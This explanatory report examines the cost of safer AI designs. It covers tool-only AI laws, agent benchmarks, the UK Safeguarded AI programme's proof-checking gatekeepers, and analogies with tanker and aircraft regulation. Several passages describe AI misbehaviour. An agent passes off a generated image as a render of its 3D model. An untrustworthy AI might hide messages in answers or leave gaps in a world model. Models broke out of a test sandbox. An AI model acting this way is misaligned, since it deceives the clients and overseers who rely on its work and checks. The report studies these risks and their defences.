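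This reasoning applies to society as a whole. A single developer that gave up agents would lose its customers and receive only a small part of the benefit, as in the earlier example of two developers. If only one country adopted the law, it might face a similar problem, but Sytsma did not model competition between countries.

Not everyone within a country would lose from a tool-only law, either. In the agent economy's formula, doubling the workforce by adding agents raises output by 57 percent, but it lowers what one more worker adds to output by about 22 percent. If wages fell too, human workers would earn less until new machines and better technology made up the loss, and the owners of the agents would gain. Workers might therefore support the law even if it made the economy smaller. Sytsma did not estimate how people would share the gains.

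### Assumptions that favour agents

Sytsma assumes that developers have already made agents safe, which would remove the main reason for a tool-only law. The simulations therefore estimate what society would lose by keeping such a law after it was no longer needed. While agents remain unsafe, accidents and emergency shutdowns would cancel some of the gains from agents, so society would lose less from the law than the simulations estimate.

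The agent economy's formula also treats agents and human workers as interchangeable. If some tasks still required people, Amdahl's law would limit the gains from agents too. If agents could do half of the work on every product, the same number of people could produce at most twice as much, even with unlimited agents. If agents could do 90 percent of the work, the limit would be ten times as much. Sytsma notes that growth would be much lower if AI continued to complement workers more than it replaces them, as studies of current AI find it does.

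Agents are not yet general replacements for workers. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on a test of six models with real work tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led its index of general capabilities. This result is for November 2026 and the simulations run until 2045, so it is better evidence about the next few years than about the final gap.

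The assumptions about the tool economy are much less favourable. The boost that AI gives to researchers stays the same for all 20 years, as if tools never improved. AI tools also raise output only by helping researchers to improve technology, so an accountant who uses AI to finish twice as many tax returns does not directly raise output in this model. If tools made the average worker 20 percent more productive, the model's formula for the tool economy implies that output would rise by about 13 percent before any new investment. That is about four times the 3 percent gain in the simulations, though still far less than the gain from agents.

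AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, shows how useful a tool can be. Biologists enter a protein's sequence, AlphaFold predicts its shape, and the biologists decide what to do with the prediction. But we can't tell from success in one field how much tools can do for the whole economy. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found little robust evidence of AI's overall effects on science.

Sytsma acknowledges that the simplifications probably exaggerate the benefits of agents. The estimated gap of 3.8 percentage points is best understood as the cost of a tool-only law if agents are safe, can do everything and face few practical obstacles, not as a forecast of the law's cost in its first years.

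### Agents in freelance work

The Remote Labor Index shows more directly what agents can already do by themselves. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with that of the professional who originally did the job. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

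The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. By the following summer, Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16 percent. Agents can probably do more now, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgraded Fable in November.

Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours for each project and could use more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. These changes make the score a better measure of what customers could get from agents, but make it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved.

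The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount each time and succeeded in 15.8 percent of projects, each acceptable result would cost roughly $950, more than the average value of a project. If a later model succeeded in 40 percent of projects at the same budget, each acceptable result would cost $375. Agents would then be cheaper than a professional on average, and a law against them would cost the economy considerably more.

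This estimate leaves out the work of checking which results are acceptable. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. It built only a crude 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not come from the model. Evaluators could discover this only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety tried to automate such checks, but its AI judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted about 6 percent. A client would therefore still need someone who understood the work to check it, which reduces the advantage of agents over tools.

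The index does not compare agents with professionals who use the same AI as a tool, which is the comparison that matters for a tool-only law. Suppose a designer takes ten hours to complete a project alone and one hour with a tool. If an agent could do the project without help, the law would add one hour of work for the designer, not ten. For the 84 percent of projects in which Fable 5 did not match the professional, the economy might lose nothing, because the client would need a person anyway. A fair test would give the same projects to agents alone and to professionals with AI tools, and compare the cost and quality of the results.

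### Ideas and tests in science

What science would lose under a tool-only law depends partly on whether it takes longer to find a good idea or to test it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes a case in which AI found an idea quickly. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade finding out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before they had published the result, Penadés described the problem to Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist. Within two days it produced five possible explanations, and its top-ranked explanation was the same as the team's. Google DeepMind calls Co-Scientist an agent, but a tool-only law could probably allow this use of it, since a person chose the question and people would have to test the answer.

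When ideas become easier to find, testing them becomes the bottleneck, and this case can't show how much faster the tests would be if agents ran them. If the test is a computer simulation, an agent could try thousands of ideas while a scientist was still approving the first few, so a tool-only law would slow research greatly. In a clinical trial, patients need months to recover whether or not a person approves each step, so the law would make much less difference.

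## AI with mathematical safety guarantees and the UK Safeguarded AI programme

A tool has to wait for a person partly because nobody can be sure that its next step is safe. If a computer could prove that each step was safe enough, an AI system could act by itself and its users would avoid the delay. This is the aim of guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three parts that such a system needs:

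- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

Developers currently rely mostly on tests to check that AI is safe, but tests can't rule out dangerous behaviour. OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later reduced failures to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

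### A power-grid controller

Suppose an AI controls the generators of a small power grid, whose frequency has to stay close to 50 hertz. The frequency falls when people use more power than the generators supply and rises when they use less. In the world model, every 100 megawatts of shortfall lowers the frequency by 0.1 hertz, and demand can rise or fall by up to 300 megawatts in the next minute. The safety specification requires a frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.

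In the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, a gatekeeper is a system that lets an AI act only where a proof bounds the risk. Suppose supply and demand on a power grid are equal, and the AI proposes to save fuel by switching off a generator that supplies 150 megawatts. In the worst case, demand also rises by 300 megawatts, and the 450-megawatt shortfall lowers the frequency to 49.55 hertz. The verifier allows the action. Switching off 250 megawatts could lower the frequency to 49.45 hertz, so the verifier rejects it and a simpler backup controller takes over.

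The backup also makes the proofs easier, as Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The verifier only has to prove that the backup could still rescue the grid after the AI's next couple of steps, not that the AI will always be safe.

Nobody has to understand or trust the AI, because the verifier checks only the AI's proposed actions. When simple arithmetic isn't enough to check a proposal, the AI can supply a proof with it. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a small, simple program can check it.

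An untrustworthy AI might still hide a message in its choice between several safe answers. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, so it conveys at most one bit beyond the solution. The low-bandwidth oracle uses the same idea, but with a list of harmless answers instead of a proof.

### Where the cost lies

The example needs only a few numbers, but a national grid has thousands of generators, power lines and substations, and much of its supply depends on the weather. Engineers would have to describe all of this well enough for people to rely on the proofs.

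The world model must cover everything that can really happen, but it doesn't have to be exact. For instance, nobody can predict exactly when people will turn on their kettles, so the grid model allows for any change in demand up to 300 megawatts. That limits the AI to switching off at most 200 megawatts of generators. If demand never really changes by more than 200 megawatts, the AI could safely switch off 300, so the fuel burned by the extra 100 megawatts of generators is wasted, which is a performance tax.

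Even a cautious model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a system proved safe for n steps will actually be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If demand exceeds the limit in one minute out of a million, the grid is safe for a day (1,440 minutes) with a probability of at least 99.86 percent, but the guarantee falls to 59 percent for a year. One solution is to approve the AI for a short period and shut it down unless it passes a new check.

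Historically, the proofs also took a great deal of work. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann estimates that verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who verified seL4, reported in 2009 that the proof was about 200,000 lines long, more than 20 lines for each line of code. At seL4's rate of about 340 lines of code per person-year, a program with a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and larger programs have tended to be harder to verify per line.

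From 2012 to 2017, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme that used verified components such as seL4 to protect real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries people. Expert attackers could not break into the helicopter's flight-control software. But few companies would pay this much for security when their competitors sold ordinary software.

### AI makes proofs cheaper

AI now does much of this work. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI has also become better at proofs about software, but results vary. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, on which ordinary AI models wrote verified code for 82 percent of the tasks in one proof language but only 27 percent in another. In 2026 a team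 that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean. The team also proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original.

A much harder proof followed in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A version with only 76,000 lines appeared five days after the first. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both by computer in *Alpöge/Claude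 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The seL4 team produced about 7,400 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, one person would need about ten years to write even the short version and 2,300 years to write the long one. The comparison is rough, since proofs about numbers differ from proofs about software, and the main difficulty with the Riemann hypothesis was finding the idea. But it shows that the length of a proof is no longer much of an obstacle. A reader who trusts Lean doesn't have to read all 17 million lines and only needs to check which statement the proof establishes and which assumptions it uses.

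Mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines and agree on what it means, but no comparable statement exists of what it means for a power grid to be safe.

### Models and specifications remain expensive

A correct proof can leave out a property that users need. The theorem about zlib would hold even for a program that simply copied every file, because "decompressing" the copy would return the original. Users also want the compressed file to be smaller, and someone has to think of adding that requirement to the theorem.

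The grid specification has a more dangerous gap, because an AI could keep the frequency at 50 hertz by cutting off a hospital whenever demand was high. Engineers could forbid this, but they would then have to include the hospital in the world model and think of every other customer who needs protection.

A general rule against harm would make such a list unnecessary. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the UK programme's original thesis, David Dalrymple suggests limiting the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. To prove that an action meets this rule, the verifier needs a mathematical definition of injury and a model of what would have happened without the AI.

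Safe advice is even harder to specify. Whether a chatbot's answer about a diet is harmful depends on the reader's health and on what the reader does next. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A rule against advice that the AI believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider difficult.

Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. A proof can show that the probability of a blackout is below one in 10,000 a year, but not whether that is low enough. The UK programme funds social scientists to find ways for the people affected to make such decisions.

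AI can help here too, for example by drafting models from scientific papers or finding cases that a specification has missed. But an AI that wrote the world model without supervision could make mistakes or deliberately leave a gap, so Ammann wants people to be able to audit the result. The need for human audits limits how much money AI can save. If proofs made up 90 percent of the cost of a verified system and became free, Amdahl's law implies that the system would be at most ten times cheaper.

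### A critic who likes formal verification

Zac Hatfield-Dodds develops Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supported formal verification as one safety method among several but argued that its advocates claim too much for it.

One objection was that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for current verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, but a gatekeeper avoids this problem because it checks a large AI's actions, not its internal workings.

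Hatfield-Dodds also argued that a world model only shifts the problem to convincing people that the model matches reality. Ammann replied that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least states them where people can examine them. This is an advantage, but it doesn't make the assumptions true. Stating them helps most where experts already understand the system well enough to notice a bad assumption.

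The two sides disagree most clearly about machines that make DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that these machines should make something only if given a proof that it is safe. Hatfield-Dodds said this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann thinks a cautious model could need much less progress than that. To show that a virus can't infect people, it may be enough to show that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that the test is too hard for now.

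Omohundro described a simpler version in the discussion of Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would write a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. Engineers could plausibly prove this, because it concerns the machine rather than human biology. But the machine would be no safer than the sequences the board permitted, and researchers could make a new sequence only after the board had approved it.

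Hatfield-Dodds's most important objection concerning adoption was that verified software can't compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If people still use ordinary AI for those tasks, they need another way to make it safe. Ammann concedes that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, but considers it a good fit for power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. Many narrow systems could together cover much of the economy. A commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work they could cover. That figure is needed to judge how uncompetitive the design is, but Ammann's reply to the critics does not estimate it.

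Another commenter called the whole approach vaporware, a product that people advertise but never deliver. A supporter answered that the main proposals were less than two years old and that projects in the UK programme should serve as tests.

### The programme's three targets

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, announced the Safeguarded AI programme in April 2024. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported a budget of £59 million and a plan to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one field. Dalrymple, the first programme director, wanted to disprove three claims:

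- Nobody can define real-world safety in mathematical terms.
- Even with such a specification, an AI that provably meets it would not be economically competitive.
- Even if developers could build such an AI, nobody would use it, because companies would choose mainstream AI.

To challenge the first claim, researchers would build software that helps engineers and scientists who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications. To challenge the second, they would train an AI to control an important system in a simulation. The AI would have to perform better and withstand problems better than uncertified alternatives, and come with a proof. To challenge the third, an organisation would have to use a safeguarded AI in its actual operations.

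ARIA planned for a single organisation to do the machine-learning work, and its funding page for *Safeguarded AI* describes an £18 million award to a non-profit with strong security. Dalrymple wanted the security because a method that makes AI obey any specification could also make it obey a dangerous one.

Other teams looked for customers, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) mentions nine of these teams. One, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. This was only preparation for a safeguarded AI, which suggests how much human work the modelling takes.

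The programme looked for fields where companies hesitate to use AI because it is unreliable. A guarantee is worth money in those fields, so the alignment tax might even be negative. Success would have been good evidence that gatekeepers can compete in power grids or drug supply. It would have been weaker evidence that they can compete in office work, where customers already use agents without such guarantees.

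### A game between two players

Dalrymple also hoped that good results would change international politics. If experts agreed that gatekeepers were practical, states or developers might agree to use the most powerful AI only through them. The restriction would last until states or developers could protect themselves against dangerous AI. Dalrymple thought the agreement could hold if developing that protection took less than 15 years and the restricted systems yielded more than 5 percent of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime.

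These conditions come from a model in Appendix B of the thesis (ARIA, 2024), which includes all the model's formulas. Two players each choose between gatekeepers and unrestricted AI. If there is no accident, a player that wins the race with unrestricted AI gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 0.10. If there is an accident, both get 0. The probability of an accident is 50 percent with unrestricted AI and 0.6 percent with gatekeepers. If only one player uses gatekeepers, that player has a 5 percent chance of winning.

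Gatekeepers are less profitable, but only for a limited time. The fraction of the total value that they preserve is

α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

where T is the number of years the restriction lasts, α₀ is the fraction of the normal profit that players earn during those years, and γ is the value today of a dollar next year. With a yearly interest rate of 5.33 percent, γ is about 0.95. If the programme succeeded, Dalrymple expected the restriction to last ten years and yield 16.9 percent of the normal profit. The ten years account for about 40 percent of the total value and everything afterwards for 60 percent, so α is 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66.

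The model also assumes that players who use gatekeepers share the benefits, so the loser of the race gets at least 99 percent as much as the winner. These are the expected results for one player:

| | The other uses gatekeepers | The other uses unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uses gatekeepers | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Uses unrestricted AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

For example, a player that uses unrestricted AI against a rival with gatekeepers has a 95 percent chance of winning and then a 50 percent chance of avoiding an accident. That gives an expected payoff of 0.475, and the small chance that the rival wins adds about 0.03.

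In the earlier example of two developers, each gained by dropping the restriction whatever the other did. Here a player does better with gatekeepers if the other uses them too (0.66 instead of 0.51), because an accident is likely enough to outweigh the prize. If the other player doesn't use them, racing is better (0.28 instead of 0.08). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. An agreement needs no fines, but each side has to be confident that the other will keep it. With these figures, a player should choose gatekeepers only if it thinks the other is at least 57 percent likely to do so.

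### What the model leaves out

The condition about economic value matters little. Gatekeepers have to preserve about 51 percent of the total value for an agreement to hold, and according to the formula, they would do so even if they earned nothing for 13 years. Earning 5 percent of the normal profit would extend this only to about 14 years. This is because the model assumes that players get the full value of AI afterwards and can wait that long. A government might be able to, but few companies could survive 13 years without income.

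The probability of an accident matters much more. Dalrymple chose 50 percent as the least confident assumption, not as an estimate based on evidence. If players believed the risk was below about 34 percent and everything else stayed the same, each would again gain by dropping gatekeepers. At 10 percent, a player that dropped them alone would expect a payoff of 0.89 instead of 0.66. Successful demonstrations in power grids would not persuade such a player, because they don't show how dangerous unrestricted AI is.

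The agreement also depends on the winner sharing the benefits of AI with the loser. If the loser of a race between two players with gatekeepers got only a tenth of the winner's value, as with unrestricted AI, each player would expect a value of 0.36 from keeping the agreement and 0.48 from breaking it. States would therefore have to negotiate how to share the benefits of AI as well as how to restrict it.

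Finally, in reality there are more than two players. If a single violation is enough to restart the race, and each of five rivals has a 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is only 59 percent. With six rivals it is 53 percent, below the 57 percent the model requires.

### Checking compliance

Proofs could give players some of the confidence they need. A state could check another state's proof on its own computer, without having to trust the people who wrote it. Cryptography might let the other state show that a valid proof exists without revealing its contents. This is one reason Dalrymple wanted the programme's basic software to be open source.

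An inspector also has to know that the proof belongs to the system that is running. Ammann suggests using cryptographic signatures and chips that are hard to tamper with. Even then, the proof shows only that one system is safe. A state could present a gatekeeper to inspectors and run an unrestricted AI in another data centre, so a treaty would also have to cover the hardware.

A national law would face the same problem on a smaller scale. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argued that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, just as companies may not sell drugs without them. Regulators already demand extensive evidence for aircraft software. This requirement would remove the competitive disadvantage within one country, but it would effectively ban general-purpose assistants if nobody can write a specification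 for them.

### The change of course

On 28 November 2025, less than two years after the first version of the thesis, ARIA announced it was stopping the machine-learning part of the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that several new models in a row had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose AI would probably soon have most of the capabilities the specialised team was supposed to develop. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would get the £18 million. ARIA moved the money to the tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

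ARIA cancelled the work before anyone had trained the AI that was meant to beat uncertified alternatives, so the decision is not evidence that provably safe AI is uneconomic. If anything, Dalrymple's explanation suggests that the technical side was becoming cheaper, because developers of ordinary AI were paying for much of it.

In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the planned second round of projects in fields such as energy and supply chains, although existing projects could finish. ARIA had hoped to show that offering powerful AI through a gatekeeper was much safer than offering it as a general-purpose chat service. It cancelled the round because, according to its programme page for *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available.

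A gatekeeper reduces the risk only if people can't get the same abilities from an AI without one. If a company puts its AI behind a gatekeeper while anyone can download a similar AI that has none, the company bears the alignment tax and the danger remains. In the model, the number of players grows from two to everyone with enough computing power.

Ammann took over as director and published a new thesis in May 2026. In it, Ammann judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann had worked on the programme from the start, but this was an assessment, not a report that states had negotiated over the idea and rejected it. The assessment is compatible with Dalrymple's model, which allowed about 14 years. If AI progresses faster than expected, states have less time to develop gatekeepers and agree on them before unrestricted systems become dangerous, so even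 an agreement worth keeping may come too late.

Dalrymple's third claim, that nobody would use such an AI, also remains untested, because no organisation has had to choose between a finished gatekeeper and a mainstream AI.

### Verified software instead of gatekeepers

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to prove that important software and hardware are secure. One aims to protect code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals described fast work in eight-week periods, with an independent team attacking the results of each.

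This kind of verification is easier to specify because engineers can define precisely what it means for a program never to write outside its own memory, but not what it means for a chatbot never to harm anyone. It is also easier to adopt because a water company can buy a verified firewall even if its rivals don't, and can keep using whatever AI it likes. If AI makes the proofs cheap enough, the company may choose the verified firewall simply because it is the better product.

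The disadvantage is that the AI remains unrestricted. One commenter on Ammann's reply to critics welcomed better software security but did not consider it an AI safety agenda. Ammann argues that better security would stop criminals and rogue AI systems from doing some of the worst damage. Both can be right, since a secure power grid limits what an attacker can do with a computer but doesn't prevent them from, for example, deceiving the grid's staff.

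The new projects also include work on containing AI agents, which could make boxing more reliable. A verified sandbox might have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking out of their test environment in July 2026. It would not necessarily have prevented the three incidents that Anthropic reported that month, in which a misunderstanding had left the internet connection open. To prevent those, the specification would have to cover how people set up the sandbox as well as the software inside it.

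## Double-hull tankers and certified aircraft software

Shipowners and aircraft makers have long had to choose between safer designs and cheaper ones, and in both industries regulators required the safer ones. Almost every large oil tanker now has a double hull, and airliners carry software that took years to certify.

### Tankers before the Exxon Valdez

A single-hull tanker has one layer of steel between its oil and the sea. A double hull adds a second layer, and the space between the two holds no oil, so an accident can tear the outer hull without causing a spill. In 2009 the double-hull tanker SKS Satilla hit a sunken oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The collision cut a huge gash in its outer hull, but no oil escaped, as the law firm Blank Rome notes in *The Legacy of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*.

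According to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), a review for the US Coast Guard, one of the largest tankers cost $80.5 million with a double hull and $70 million without. Depending on their size, double-hull tankers cost 9 to 17 percent more to build and 5 to 13 percent more to run than single-hull tankers.

An owner who paid for double hulls when competitors did not could hardly recover the cost. Even the largest tanker companies controlled less than 5 percent of the market, so customers could easily hire another ship. From 1992 to 1995, freight rates averaged only about 60 percent of what a new tanker needed to cover its costs and earn a 10 percent return. Brokers believed that customers preferred better ships at the same price, but would not confirm that customers paid more for them. In 1990, only 4 percent of the world's tankers had double hulls.

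Congress could have imposed the same cost on every owner, but efforts to make it do so failed for 15 years, The Seattle Times reported in *Battle in Congress* (1989). Oil and shipping companies lobbied against them. In 1978 the United States asked an international conference to require double bottoms, which protect a ship when it runs aground but not when another ship hits its side. Only France supported the proposal. Congress was then reluctant to pass a national rule because it would have raised costs for US ships but not for their foreign competitors.

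In March 1989 the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil. That August, the Senate still rejected a double-hull requirement, 51 to 48. Independent tanker owners also opposed double hulls. When their association, Intertanko, surveyed its members on ten ways to reduce spills, complete double hulls came last, according to the Oil and Gas Journal's *API Conference Highlights Tanker Designs, Spill Plans* (1990).

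### A rule for every ship in US waters

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Its double-hull requirement applied to foreign ships in US waters as well as American ones, so US owners no longer had to fear cheaper competitors on the same routes. According to the National Research Council, the United States accounted for about 30 percent of the oil moved by sea, and foreign-owned or foreign-registered tankers carried almost all of its seaborne imports. Their owners could not easily give up such a large market.

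Tankers ordered after June 1990 needed a double hull to trade in US waters. The largest existing single-hull tankers had to leave the US trade at the age of 28 in 1995 and at 23 from 2000. After 2010, the Act excluded single-hull tankers of 5,000 gross tons or more, except those that unloaded at an offshore port or into smaller vessels, which could continue until 2015.

In November 1990 the United States proposed a similar rule to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, and this time other states agreed. According to IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers*, tankers of 5,000 deadweight tons or more ordered after 6 July 1993 needed a double hull or an alternative that IMO had approved. Existing ships could stay in service for up to 30 years, because shipyards could not replace them all at once. States probably found the rule easier to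 accept than in 1978 because many owners now needed double hulls for the US market. A worldwide rule also stopped those owners' rivals from using cheaper ships elsewhere.

IMO shortened the timetable after the tanker Erika sank off France in December 1999, and again in December 2003, a year after the Prestige spilled 63,000 tonnes of oil off Spain. The second revision moved the final date for single-hull ships from 2007 to 2005 for some ships and from 2015 to 2010 for others, with some exceptions, MarineLink reported.

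The extra cost of double hulls was small once every owner had to pay it, although a single owner could not have recovered it. The National Research Council estimated that building and running a double-hull world fleet for 20 years would cost about $30 billion more than a single-hull one, or about 10 cents per barrel of oil. That was a tenth of the cost of transport, which made up 5 to 10 percent of the delivered price. Passing on the whole cost would therefore make oil 0.5 to 1 percent more expensive.

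The US double-hull requirement may not have been worth its cost. Brown and Savage (1996), in *The economics of double-hulled tankers*, compared that cost with the spill damage the requirement would prevent. In their most probable scenario, the benefits were 20 percent of the costs.

### Fewer spills, for several reasons

The National Research Council calculated that replacing a mostly single-hull fleet with double-hull vessels would prevent four out of five spills from collisions and groundings, and reduce the oil lost in such accidents by two thirds. These accidents caused about 70 percent of the oil spilled from tankers and barges, so the total would fall by nearly half if nothing else changed.

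Real accidents later showed a similar result for tankers. In accidents that the US Coast Guard investigated from 2001 to 2008, double hulls reduced spill size by an average of 62 percent for tanker ships, but only 20 percent for barges.

Spills had already become rarer before most ships had double hulls. ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* counts 358 spills of at least 7 tonnes worldwide in the 1990s, 181 in the 2000s and 63 in the 2010s, but more than half of all large spills since 1970 happened in the 1970s. Spills in US waters also fell sharply between 1991 and 1995, which double hulls can't explain because the Act did not force any ship to retire until 1995.

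Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, tried to separate the effect of double hulls from that of the Act's other measures, such as higher liability and better inspections. They modelled the number of US spills from 1976 to 2004, accounting for the amount of oil shipped, its price, and the number and size of tankers. They estimated that the other measures reduced spills of more than 10,000 gallons by about 63 percent, and double hulls reduced spills further in three of their four models. The 63 percent figure is uncertain because it includes the effect of anything else that changed around 1991 that the model left out.

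Liability may therefore have reduced spills as much as the new design did. It lets owners find the cheapest way to avoid spills, and the Act removed the limit on what grossly negligent owners had to pay. But liability works only if a company can pay for the damage. An oil company can pay for a spill, but no AI developer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Liability can also drive away companies with a lot to lose. Some major oil companies left the tanker business largely to avoid it.

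The double-hull rule also had gaps. More than half of the double-hull tankers below 160,000 deadweight tons had cargo tanks that spanned the ship's full width. The National Research Council calculated that these ships would lose about twice as much oil in an accident as double-hull tankers with divided tanks. Four of the 19 double-hull designs it studied could become unstable during loading or unloading. The council recommended that the Coast Guard also limit how much oil a new design would likely lose.

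Owners of old ships could also get around the rule by carrying less oil, so that the pressure at the bottom of the tank was lower than that of the sea outside and a hole would let water in before it let oil out. The international rules let ships loaded this way sail until they were 30 years old, and the US exemption let them unload offshore. Together, these provisions almost cancelled the US age limit for large single-hull tankers.

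### How regulators certify aircraft software

Double-hull rules prescribe a design, but the aviation standard DO-178C mainly prescribes the evidence that a manufacturer needs for its software. How much evidence it needs depends on the worst effect a failure could have:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | Every condition that affects a decision |
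| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew | Every statement in the program |
| D | Minor, such as a slight inconvenience | The main requirements only |
| E | None | Nothing |

Suppose an alarm should sound if an aircraft is close to the ground and its landing gear is up. At level A, engineers have to show that each of the two conditions matters by itself. Three tests are enough: the alarm sounds when the aircraft is low with its gear up, but not when it is high with its gear up or low with its gear down. If an alarm depended on ten such conditions, engineers would need at least 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

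Engineers also have to trace the code back to written requirements, which helps them find parts that serve no approved purpose. All this takes a lot of work. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) estimates that writing the detailed tests takes two days per function on average, or about nine person-years for a program with 1,000 functions. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on a verification tool, estimates that certifying a complex level A system costs at least $25 million and takes at least five years. Each line of code costs about $100, and engineers produce only 3 to 12 lines per day, though this is still faster than the original proof of seL4.

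Only part of this cost is comparable to an alignment tax, since a manufacturer would test its flight software even without a standard. The levels also limit the cost, because a company needs the most expensive evidence for the flight controls but not for the screens passengers watch films on.

DO-178C is formally a set of recommendations, according to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020). Regulators accept it as a way to show that an airliner's software is safe, and a manufacturer that uses another method has to convince them that it is just as good. A manufacturer that did neither could not sell the airliner, because airlines cannot carry passengers in one that regulators have not certified.

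### Proofs in place of tests

A supplement called DO-333 allows manufacturers to replace some tests with formal verification but doesn't require it. Its use therefore shows whether companies choose formal verification when they have to produce strong evidence anyway.

Airbus replaced traditional tests of small pieces of critical software with proofs, starting with programs for the A400M, A380 and A350, according to *Software is infrastructure* (2025). Collins Aerospace used automated verification tools to generate tests and review its work, which can save hundreds of person-days on a large system. But *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) found that few businesses were considering DO-333 because they expected formal methods to be expensive. One reason for the expected expense was that regulators need evidence that the verification tool itself is reliable.

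Formal verification could compete for aircraft software because the alternative was also expensive. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) estimates that checking the software already took up more than half of its development cost, so a proof that replaced some of this work could save money. If AI developers had to produce similarly strong evidence, they might also choose proofs for the parts of their systems where proofs are possible. Without such a requirement, their alternative to a proof is a few cheap tests.

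### The Boeing 737 MAX

A certificate protects passengers only if the people who issue it know what they are approving. When certifying a new aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX entered service under this system in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

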